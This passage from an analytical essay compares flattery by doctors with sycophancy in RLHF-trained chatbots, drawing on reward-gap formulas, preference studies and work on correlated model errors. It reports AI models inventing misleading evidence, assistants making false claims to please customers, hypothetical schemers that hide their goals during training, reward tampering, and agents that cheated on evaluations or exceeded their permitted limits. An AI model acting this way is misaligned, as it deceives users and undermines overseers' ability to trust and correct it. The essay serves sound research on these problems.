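Shapira and colleagues use a term of the same form as a penalty, which they subtract from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the simple case above, it equals the reward gap. To apply it, a developer would need a program that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult because an answer can endorse a belief just by what it leaves out.

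Their proof concerns a score that developers control. It doesn't show that a doctor's conscience works like a number subtracted from his ratings. The illustration is useful mainly because it shows that a truth motive has to outweigh the strength of patients' preferences. A conscience strong enough for a doctor whose patients mildly prefer antibiotics may fail him when they insist.

### When the average misleads

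Answers of the same kind rarely earn the same reward. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 and 99 out of 100 corrections score 0, but the other correction explains viruses so clearly and kindly that it scores 3. On average, raters favour agreement by 0.97. Agreement starts at 20% and rises to 36% at β = 1, but falls to 27% at β = 2 and below 1% at β = 4. This happens because the exponential gives the high-scoring correction more weight as β increases, until it makes up nearly all the answers.

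Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, and they can also go in the other direction if a few agreeing answers score extremely high. The average gap reliably predicts the direction of change only when selection for approval is weak. A developer who plans to select strongly needs to know what the highest-scoring answers look like.

### What raters preferred

Sharma and colleagues estimated how much real raters favour agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic data set and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

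Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. But no single feature changed the chance that they would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. A preference of 56 to 44 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. With that gap, the formula implies that a model that agreed with the user 20% of the time would then agree 24% of the time at β = 1, 40% at β = 4 and 74% at β = 10.

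This estimate averages over many kinds of request, and in most of them the user may have held no false belief. Sharma and colleagues therefore also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time.

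Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction over the flattering answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A chatbot that tells the patient antibiotics won't help may therefore need to explain why in order to be rated above one that agrees with her. The reward gap depends on how well the model can correct someone as well as on what raters like.

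### Testing the formula

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and thinks it does. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

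Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer, and similar for reward models of very different sizes.

Training can make a model more sycophantic overall even though the scores favoured correction on most questions, because a model that rarely agrees at first has much more room to increase its agreement than to reduce it. Suppose that raters favour correction by 1 on six questions out of ten and agreement by 1 on the other four, and that the model starts by agreeing 20% of the time. At β = 4, agreement falls below 1% on the six questions but rises to 93% on the four, which raises the average from 20% to about 38%.

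To see whether the gaps predicted behaviour, Shapira and colleagues used *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores without changing the model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions whose scores favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF training than before it.

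The gaps came from answers written by different models, so the prediction could have failed. But the same kind of reward model both measured the gap and picked the answers, which makes this better evidence for the mechanism than for what human raters would choose. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion weights, and commercial ones may score differently. The researchers told the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and an instruction to be supportive may also make the writing warmer or more confident. Some of the gap could come from reward models scoring that style higher.

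Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find the supportive answer kinder even if he doesn't believe it, or he may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute much to the bias, it should be worst when the same person asks the question and rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who asked the questions produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent judges, but they did not test this.

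The patient with the cold clicks the thumbs-up button on a reply to her own misconception, whereas Sharma's crowd-workers judged replies to other people's. If the conjecture is right, her clicks reflect a larger reward gap than a crowd-worker's rating of the same reply. A developer who switched from crowd-workers' ratings to users' clicks would then increase the pressure to flatter, even with the same β and the same number of ratings. To test this directly, researchers could show the same set of answers to the people who asked the questions and to a group of strangers, and compare their choices.

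### When approval rises and correctness does not

The formula concerns agreement with a belief the user has stated. Users with no opinion can also come to approve of wrong answers, if the model gets better at making those answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happened in ordinary RLHF. The result is well known, but later work has cast doubt on much of it.

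They trained small open models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbots' replies. In the second, the model wrote programs. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

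People then judged each model's answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the first task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the second, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct.

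| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The models trained to answer questions invented evidence that sounded more convincing, or picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and they contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which many faulty programs now passed. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

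In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than in the main run. On the questions, the arguments were often unconvincing because the model wasn't rewarded for improving them. Reinforcement learning alone therefore wasn't enough to make wrong answers persuasive, and the imperfect reward probably caused that effect in the main run.

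The probe did little better than chance on these models, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages to about a tenth of their usual length during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The trained model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model, which hadn't seen the passage at all, couldn't have told whether an answer was correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

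They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. To find out which change mattered, they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning also had an effect.

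The rerun covered only one of the three experiments and had no human judges, so it can't show whether people would have accepted fewer wrong answers from the new model. The cuts were also less severe in programming, where they affected about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the criticism, includes their side's reply that cutting long texts is common in training software and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long document.

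The criticism is a good objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects this large, because a developer who wanted correct answers would give the model the passage. But the reward model that lacked the passage is an unusually pure example of a lay judge because, like Plato's jury of children, it could respond only to how the argument sounded. Together, the original experiment and the rerun suggest that similar training can teach a model either to be correct or just to sound correct, depending on what information the model and its judge have.

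The shopping assistants of Liang and colleagues don't share this flaw, since they had the product information. Training for satisfaction made them use more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unsupported claims, in addition to the false claims and paltering already described.

### Why the number of scores does not settle the strength

Best-of-N selection shows how the number of answers differs from the strength of selection. Suppose again that a model agrees 20% of the time, and a judge picks the highest-scoring of four answers. If the judge scores every agreeing answer above every correction, a correction is chosen only when all four answers are corrections, so the chosen answer agrees 59% of the time. If the judge scores every correction higher, the chosen answer agrees about 0.2% of the time. If the scores are unrelated to agreement, the chosen answer still agrees 20% of the time, however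 many answers the judge compares.

Sharma and colleagues took this to an extreme with a model they had told to flatter. The reward model for Claude 2 chose the best of 4,096 answers to each misconception, which reduced sycophancy. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the chosen answer still flattered the user about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% under an ideal judge that picked a true answer whenever there was one. In that 25% of cases, the model had apparently produced thousands of answers, none of which corrected the misconception. The result therefore depended on both the judge's preferences and the answers available to it.

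Longer training doesn't necessarily increase the pressure either. In the ideal formula, a model with a gap of 1 and β = 2 settles at 65% agreement, whether it takes ten thousand scored answers to get there or ten million. More ratings mainly help the reward model learn what raters like. Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that no amount of preference data could remove sycophancy, because people's choices mix agreement with quality, but offers no experiments to support this.

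### A career and a training run

A doctor may receive fewer judgments than a model, even over a long career. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day, 220 days a year, for 30 years has 165,000 consultations, but most patients say nothing about the advice they got. If one in a hundred leaves a review, he receives 1,650 judgments in his career, many of them long after the consultation. The reward model that Wen and colleagues built on general preferences learned from 38,716 comparisons, and their reinforcement learning used 8,525 questions.

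Reviews are also much noisier than comparisons. A patient's rating reflects the waiting room and the speed of her recovery as well as the prescription, and she never sees what a different doctor would have told her, whereas a rater sees two answers to the same question side by side. Suppose that refusing an antibiotic lowers a patient's rating of the doctor by a tenth of a star on average, while reviews vary by about one star for other reasons. He would need about 800 reviews from patients he refused and 800 from patients he gave one to before he could clearly distinguish the difference from chance. About 280 comparisons would be enough to detect a 56-to-44 preference for agreement, if the answers in each pair differed in little else.

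A single judgment, however, can affect a person far more than a model. The doctor in the first example gave in partly because he remembered one bad review. He can see disappointment on a patient's face, imagine a complaint and change his habits that afternoon, whereas training usually changes a model only slightly after each batch of answers.

A doctor can also avoid selection by approval if he ignores his reviews, takes a post where colleagues send him patients, or retires early, while a model cannot avoid the next update. This freedom protects the individual doctor more than it protects patients. Suppose 20% of a town's patients see doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds, and the odds that a patient sees one of these doctors rise by 5% a year. After 30 years the odds have grown 4.3 times, and these doctors treat 52% of patients, although no doctor has changed his advice. The reweighting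 formula gives the same result when β times the gap is about 1.5.

This suggests a common scale for people and models. The measure is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio: the odds of agreeing when approval is at stake, divided by the odds when it isn't. It estimates β times the gap, minus any penalty for agreeing. To measure doctors, a researcher could send them the same case file with and without a note that the patient wants an antibiotic. If the note raised the share who prescribed one from 20% to 40%, the measure would be about 1.0. For a model, she could compare the odds of agreeing before and after training on approval.

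The evidence already described allows a rough comparison. Training for customer satisfaction raised one shopping assistant's false claims about a missing feature from 11.8% to 67.9%, which is a pressure of about 2.8. The largest difference between the forensic experts hired by opposing sides was 0.85 standard deviations, or about 1.5 on the same scale by a standard conversion. If the two sides influenced their experts equally in opposite directions, each exerted a pressure of about 0.8. The ratio between these figures means little because the tasks were very different, and the experts had heard one short talk while the assistant had gone through a full course of training. A fair test would give doctors and models the same patients.

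The analogy with human experts probably understates the risk for a model trained mainly on the satisfaction of people who can't check its answers. Side-by-side ratings reveal a preference for agreement more precisely than reviews do, and training can move a model toward agreement further than most patients can move a doctor. Where raters reward good corrections, the analogy overstates the risk, because the same strong selection makes the model correct people more often. A developer therefore needs to know which answers her raters prefer on questions that users get wrong before she can tell whether more training on their ratings will help or harm.

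## Fourth check: motives and norms that favour the truth

The doctor who prescribed the antibiotic could have refused, as many doctors do. Some think it wrong to prescribe a useless drug, and others would be embarrassed if a colleague read the notes. Truth motives like these count against agreeing in the formula for selection by approval. People who consider models the more dangerous flatterers often say that a chatbot has no such motives, because it took no oath and has no colleagues. Their argument assumes both that norms actually restrain experts from flattery and that nothing comparable restrains a model.

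### Why most scientists are honest

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists feel bound by. They judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. They treat findings as common property. They don't bend results to their own advantage, a norm Merton called *disinterestedness*. They suspend judgment until they have examined the evidence. Approval-seeking mainly violates disinterestedness.

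Merton believed that fraud was very rare in science because fellow experts can check scientists' results, so a false claim is unlikely to get them far. He compared this scrutiny to "rigorous policing". He found no satisfactory evidence for the popular explanation that scientists are unusually upright people. In his view they have the same mixture of motives as everyone else, including a strong wish to beat their rivals.

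If Merton is right, experts' honesty depends largely on who judges their work. He pointed out that physicians and lawyers have more opportunity than scientists to exploit ignorance, because their clients can't check their claims. Scientists also have an incentive to evade the norms when their relation to laypeople becomes the one that matters most. The television doctors whose recommendations often lacked evidence fit this description. Any physician could have looked up the research, but physicians didn't decide whether the programme stayed on the air.

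Merton added that the success of science makes this kind of abuse easier. Laypeople respect scientific language but can't tell whether a claim expressed in it is sound. A false claim may even seem more plausible to them than a true one because it is closer to common sense. A chatbot's answers can carry the same authority, because it writes fluent medical prose whether or not the content is correct.

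People can sincerely hold a norm and use it to criticise their colleagues even when it does little to restrain their own behaviour. Merton gives the example of the First World War, when ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a manifesto for their country, and scientists on each side accused those on the other side of bias and incompetence. They were still appealing to the norm of impartiality, because national bias is a fault only if science ought to be impartial. The forensic experts in Murrie's experiment were also appealing to a norm when most of them blamed someone else for the bias.

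Merton's remark about fraud now looks mistaken. Journals have since retracted many papers based on invented data, sometimes years after publication, so fellow experts check less thoroughly than he supposed. Freidson's doctors are further evidence of this, because they mostly kept their complaints about colleagues to themselves.

Some working scientists instead conclude from such cases that most researchers are honest because they want to know the answer. Referees rarely repeat an experiment and often don't see the raw data, so a researcher who wants to cheat usually can. If fear of exposure were the only restraint, these scientists argue, there would be far more fraud. Research also tends to pay less than other jobs open to the same people, so it may attract those who care about it for its own sake. This argument is based on experience, not measurement, and nobody knows how much fraud goes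 undetected.

Merton also allowed for conscience. He thought that scientists absorb the norms to varying degrees, and that breaking a norm they have absorbed causes them inner conflict. Conscience is hard to tell apart from policing in a laboratory whose results others will test, because both predict honesty. The two are easier to tell apart in a private consultation. A doctor who tells a patient the truth about her cold probably does so because he cares, since his peers will never hear of it and he gets no credit from them.

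### What would count as a norm in a model

Merton also described how norms come to bind people, who pass them on by precept and example, reinforce them with sanctions, and internalise them to some extent. A developer can do most of this with a model by writing a rule against flattery, training the model on answers that follow the rule, and lowering the score of answers that break it. It is harder to establish whether the model has internalised the rule.

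We could judge whether a model has a norm against flattery as we would judge a doctor. We would credit the doctor with the norm if he followed it even when doing so put him at a disadvantage and nobody was checking, not just because he could recite it. By the same standard, a model has the norm if it corrects people when agreement would please them more, does so on subjects that its training didn't cover, and continues when nothing suggests that anyone will score the answer. This standard doesn't settle whether the model feels anything like guilt.

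Asking the model about its principles is a poor substitute. A chatbot that has just told a patient to take an antibiotic for a cold can still write a good essay on why doctors shouldn't prescribe one, because its training text included many such essays.

### The rules that developers publish

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to be very helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), a set of research notes, quotes more specific lines, including a request that Claude be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and a condemnation of *epistemic cowardice*, which means giving deliberately vague answers to placate people or avoid controversy.

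This rule forbids more than false statements. Suppose the chatbot told the patient with the cold that many people feel better after antibiotics and that she knows her own body. Both statements may be true, but the reply would still be deliberately vague, to placate her. Liang's shopping assistants learned to mislead customers in much this way, and a test that counted only false statements would have missed it.

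According to *Claude's Constitution*, an outside reader's notes on the document, Anthropic also wants Claude to help people because it cares about them, not because it is driven to please them. The company regards excessive caution as a real drawback too, so Claude can't satisfy the rules by refusing to discuss colds.

Anthropic's honesty rules cover sincere claims. The blogger Zvi explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that they exempt what Anthropic calls performative assertions, such as playing devil's advocate. Zvi holds himself to a similar standard but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely. On paper, then, Anthropic asks for more honesty than many kind doctors practise. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has included a rule against sycophancy since 2025.

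A published rule affects a model only if developers turn it into training or instructions. *Enterprise Sycophancy* reports that Anthropic used the text of its rules, then about 14,000 tokens long, in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, agreement with the rules may be only one signal among several, as it is at OpenAI. When the rules conflict with what users like, the outcome depends on how much weight each signal gets, as it does for a doctor who has absorbed his profession's norms but also reads his reviews.

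The rules for AI models differ from Merton's norms in who enforces them. Scientists hold one another to norms that no single employer wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI each write the rules for their own models, train the models to follow those rules, and earn money when people use the models. A company may still enforce its rules strictly, but it has less reason to expose its own lapses than competing experts have to expose one another's.

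### Whether the rules hold when honesty costs approval

Anthropic's figures on personal guidance, which Willison quoted, are some evidence on this. An automatic classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. Honesty is likely to lose approval in these situations. Claude passed in most conversations, though less reliably in those about spirituality.

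The weaker result on spirituality resembles the pattern in human experts, whose judgments shifted most where no rule or record settled the answer. Unless people ask for agreement more often when discussing spirituality, the honesty training works less reliably in some kinds of conversation than in others, as a doctor may be strict about antibiotics but lenient about vitamins.

These figures can't show how much of Claude's frankness comes from its honesty training, because they don't cover the same model without that training. Anthropic also built the classifier used to evaluate its own model. The company has published a broader evaluation, called Constitutional Adherence, of how Claude's behaviour departs from the intentions set out in the document. Publishing it is to Anthropic's credit, but it has the same weakness, because Anthropic was again evaluating its own model.

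A direct test would vary only the disincentive to be honest. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 5% of the time when the user mentions it neutrally, and 30% of the time when she adds that she would be hurt to hear otherwise. The odds of agreeing rise about eightfold, which is a pressure of 2.1 on the logarithmic scale used to compare people and models. Suppose that after honesty training the neutral rate is still 5%, but the other rate falls to 10%. The pressure falls to about 0.7, so the training has removed roughly two thirds of it. These figures are invented, but a researcher could run the same test on a real model, and on doctors using case files instead of conversations.

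Such a test needs questions unlike those in training. If the developer trained the model not to give in to users about colds and vaccines, success on those subjects may show only that it learned those answers. Questions about investments or a user's poetry would better test whether it had learned a general rule.

### Who answers for what a chatbot says

When the doctor tells the patient that an antibiotic should clear up her cold, he gives her his word, and she can come back and complain if he was wrong. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a chatbot can't give its word in this sense. On their account, an assertion must have a descriptive function (roughly, the job of representing how things are), and whatever produces it must be open to sanction by those it deals with, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

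After pretraining alone, a model fails the first requirement because it was trained only to predict text. If developers then train it for correctness, it may meet the first requirement but not the second. *AI assertion* therefore makes the complaint that chatbots lack norms precise. Training can make their statements more accurate without making them participants in the practice that holds speakers to what they say.

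When users sanction a chatbot by clicking the thumbs-down button, they express displeasure with an answer, not a judgment that it was false. The patient is more likely to click it when the chatbot tells her the truth about antibiotics. The click may eventually make similar answers less likely, as a complaint may change a doctor's habits, but it works more as a score for approval than as a way of holding anyone to a claim.

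Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots can make assertions at all. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds strong arguments on both sides and proposes an intermediate status for chatbots, as *proto-assertors*. For a patient, however, who is accountable for a chatbot's statement matters more than whether it counts as an assertion.

Butlin and Viebahn suggest that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy. On that view, a clinic whose chatbot recommends an antibiotic has in effect recommended it. Courts have begun to reach similar results without settling the philosophical question. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case about a medical practice whose website chatbot allegedly misrepresented its doctors to consumers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the practice liable and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The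 ruling is consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision.

Liability gives the clinic a reason to want true answers, but it affects the model only if someone at the clinic or the developer responds by changing the instructions, the training or the product. The doctor, by contrast, can worry about a complaint while writing the prescription.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that making owners responsible doesn't fill the whole gap, because speakers in a conversation make commitments to each other. If the patient discovers that the advice was wrong, she can sue the clinic, but the advice came from the chatbot and not from anyone who works there. If she reproaches the chatbot, it may just apologise and give another agreeable answer.

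The two cases do differ in this way, but the difference matters little to the patient with the cold, who credited the drug with her recovery and had no complaint against anyone.

### What a model does not stand to gain

Fees, careers and reputations also tempt people to flatter. A chatbot earns no fee, doesn't worry about past bad reviews and has no earlier diagnosis to defend out of pride.

The developer's interests also shape the model, because the developer has revenue and a reputation and chooses the evaluator signals. Without such outside interests, the points above would mean that the analogy overstates the risk. If a company trains on users' clicks because satisfied users come back, it gives the model a habit that serves the company, even though the model gains nothing by it.

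A change in incentives also affects the doctor differently from a trained model. If the doctor moves to a salaried post where colleagues send him patients, he no longer has much reason to flatter patients and may stop. A model's habit of flattery is stored in its weights, so it continues even when nobody is scoring its answers, and the developer has to train the model again to remove it.

Reputation can support honesty too. A doctor who has told a patient she doesn't need an antibiotic has some reason to stand by it, because giving way would suggest he hadn't known what he was talking about. A model loses no standing when it gives way. This may be one reason post-trained models so readily abandon correct answers when users object, though training on agreeable answers could explain it on its own.

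### Saints, sycophants and habits

If training on approval makes a model flatter people, the model might have learned to seek approval or just to agree. Either kind of model would tell the patient with the cold that an antibiotic should help, but the two could behave very differently in situations that training didn't cover.

In her 2021 essay, Cotra seriously considers the possibility that a powerful model would pursue approval as a goal. She calls such models "sycophants", and they do whatever wins approval, even if it is harmful. For instance, a model that advises investors might put its clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. If people later discover this and penalise the model, it might become honest or it might learn to hide the evidence, and Cotra doubts that we could tell which.

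Her "schemers" want something else and use approval only to get it. She imagines a model that designs drugs and has acquired a drive to understand physics and chemistry, because doing so kept earning it high scores. Once it realises it is in training, it behaves exactly as a "saint" would, so that training won't remove the drive. It would give the patient an honest answer about antibiotics if its raters wanted one, and would stop caring what they wanted once they could no longer change the model. In *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, a podcast interview about the same ideas, the difficulty is that all three types produce the same output during training.

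Cotra also gives the optimists' replies to her argument. Models may never have long-term goals and may act largely from habit. Training may also produce a model that answers honestly everywhere more easily than one that does so only when people can check. These replies are stronger for present chatbots than for the much more capable systems Cotra had in mind. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes quite a positive view of how current models behave but expresses great worry about future ones.

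In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, disputed an assumption behind many such fears, that a system trained on reward will come to want reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever processes led to it. If a developer rewards a robot for putting away rubbish, training strengthens the processes the robot used to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. A desire for reward would grow only if thoughts about reward had helped to produce the behaviour. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people want food, friends and success much more directly than they want as many children as possible.

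On this view, a thumbs-up for the reply about antibiotics strengthens whatever produced it, which might be a tendency to echo the user's opinion or to sound reassuring. The model needn't represent the thumbs-up button, just as a doctor can get into the habit of reassuring people without thinking about his reviews.

TurnTrout has since withdrawn part of the argument. He had assumed that a system would not yet have learned about reward early in reinforcement learning, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it until other habits were in place. But language models already learn about reward during pretraining. In a later reply, he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may imitate the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a system that reliably prefers reward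 to completing its task.

TurnTrout's evidence includes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a model step by step towards altering its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is reassuring about tampering, but a model can choose its answers to get a high score without touching the reward function. TurnTrout acknowledges that experiments haven't yet measured whether models do this, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

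A researcher could still look for situations in which the motives lead to different behaviour:

| Situation | The model aims to tell the truth | The model has a habit of agreeing | The model aims at a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient who believes in antibiotics will score the reply | Corrects her | Agrees | Agrees |
| The same patient asks, but a physician will score the reply | Corrects her | Agrees | Corrects her |
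| Nothing suggests that anyone will score the reply | Corrects her | Agrees | Has no reason to agree |
| The model can raise its score without answering the question | Answers the question | Answers the question | Raises its score |

The model has to believe what the researcher tells it about the scoring, which is hard to ensure. A schemer who suspected a test could also imitate the honest model in every row of the table. The table is most useful for distinguishing a habit of agreeing from an aim of scoring well. A developer can train away the habit with better examples, but the same training might teach a model that aims at a high score to flatter only the raters who like flattery.

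### Pride when nobody is watching

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes complicates the contrast between wanting approval and caring about the truth. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he suggests that human brains have a built-in reward for other people's approval. This reward is strongest when we are paying attention to someone who is paying attention to us and seems pleased. It also operates when we only imagine what our friends or heroes would think, which is why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

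Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn something closer to a desire to be noticed following rules. The owner rewards only conduct he sees, whereas the human reward also responds to a person's own thoughts and plans.

If Byrnes is right, the wish for approval that made the doctor give in to his patient could also have made him refuse, depending on whose approval he had in mind. A doctor who imagines his old professor reading the prescription feels the scrutiny of his peers even when none of them is present. This would explain how Merton's norms can hold even where the people who enforce them can't see what is done.

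It is unclear whether models have anything similar. Language models learn from human writing and, as Byrnes observes, behave to some extent as if they cared what people thought of them. Some researchers find this hopeful, while others expect the resemblance to break down as models become more capable. Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right. He is more confident that agents that learn mainly by reinforcement would lack this kind of reward unless programmers built it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

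Byrnes's idea is a hypothesis about the brain, and it has drawn objections. One reader of his post thought it could explain too much, since Byrnes also uses it to explain why someone saves up for a car. Another asked whether an AI with such a reward would deceive people to win more approval, or rewrite itself so that approval came easily. Byrnes replied that he shares these concerns and has no proof either way. Comparing doctors with chatbots requires only the weaker claim that many people restrain themselves by imagining what someone they respect would think. That claim is familiar from ordinary life and doesn't depend on his account of the brain.

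### Signs that some models attend to the score

Events in 2026 have made it more plausible that a model might care how it is judged. In June, METR, which tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on tasks meant to measure its abilities. In August, METR concluded that a group of OpenAI agents that had gone beyond their permitted limits during an evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation was scored.

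Cheating alone doesn't show that a model wants a high score for its own sake. TurnTrout distinguishes wanting reward from *specification gaming*, in which a system finds an unintended way to satisfy the test. A professor who teaches only what is on the exam may want good ratings, or he may have come to see the exam as the whole job. An interest in the scoring itself is closer to what Cotra feared. But when a model's written reasoning mentions "reward", the word may loosely mean doing well, or the reward may be a means to some other end.

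Both findings come from evaluations of what models can do, not from conversations with patients, so they aren't evidence that chatbots flatter people to get good ratings. But they do weaken the claim that a model is safer than a doctor because it has nothing to gain, since a model with no fee or career may still have learned to pursue a high score.

The analogy with human experts understates the risk from a model trained mainly on lay approval, because most experts have restraints that such training doesn't provide. Doctors, for example, are held back by peers who can see their work, and some are held back by conscience even when no peer can see it. Such a model differs least from experts whose peers never see their work and who no longer care what those peers would think. The analogy overstates the risk from a model whose developer has trained it to be honest and shown that it stays honest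 when users would prefer otherwise, because the model has no income to lose by telling them the truth. Evidence that the model stays honest has to come from its behaviour, since the published rules show only what its developer wanted.

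## Fifth check: whether others can find and correct the flattery

A patient whose doctor tells her what she wants to hear can still ask another doctor. The woman with the cold might have learned from a second doctor that antibiotics do nothing against a virus. People who consider models the more dangerous flatterers point out that millions of users consult the same model, and that asking it again doesn't give them an independent opinion. Others reply that a developer can test and repair a model in ways that a hospital can't test or repair a doctor. Neither point settles the matter, because the patient has to seek the second opinion and the developer has to make the repair.

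### A second opinion and a second copy

Suppose two doctors each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent. They are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. When the first doctor is wrong, the second contradicts him 80% of the time, which warns the patient that one of them is mistaken. Two copies of a model that make identical errors are both wrong on 20% of questions, and the patient gets no such warning because the copies never disagree.

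Most pairs of advisers fall somewhere in between. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, which here runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, both are wrong in a share 0.04 + 0.16*r* of cases:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They agree | Chance that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 92% | 83% |
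| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% |

Two doctors' errors aren't fully independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and the same odd symptoms can mislead both of them. The patient can also make their errors more correlated by telling the second doctor that antibiotics have always worked for her, or by choosing an agreeable one, as some of Freidson's Bronx patients did.

A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary because it chooses its words partly at random. Asking repeatedly evens out random errors but not those the model makes consistently. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to a question scattered independently around their average, so averaging them removed the scatter, but for many models the average itself was biased.

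### How far different models share errors

The patient might instead consult a model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

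Voting among models can fail for this reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user who didn't know the law couldn't have told which model to believe.

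On some questions every model is wrong, so there is no right answer to pick out. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain with so few problems (Chen puts it between 3% and 8%), but the result suggests that pairwise figures understate how often a large group fails together.

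Some of these shared errors may not be errors. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions, but some of those questions look defective. One referred to a figure that wasn't in the data set. In another, every model chose to call for help, while the answer key said to check the pulse. No clinician has judged whether the models or the key were right. If a key is wrong, models that answer correctly will be counted as sharing a mistake.

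Models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models understood their teammates in the card game Hanabi. Copies of one model failed together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Mixing different models removed part of this excess, but most of it came from teammates whom all the models found hard to read. Doctors also find the same cases hard as each other, so highly correlated errors among models show a difference from doctors only if doctors' errors are less correlated.

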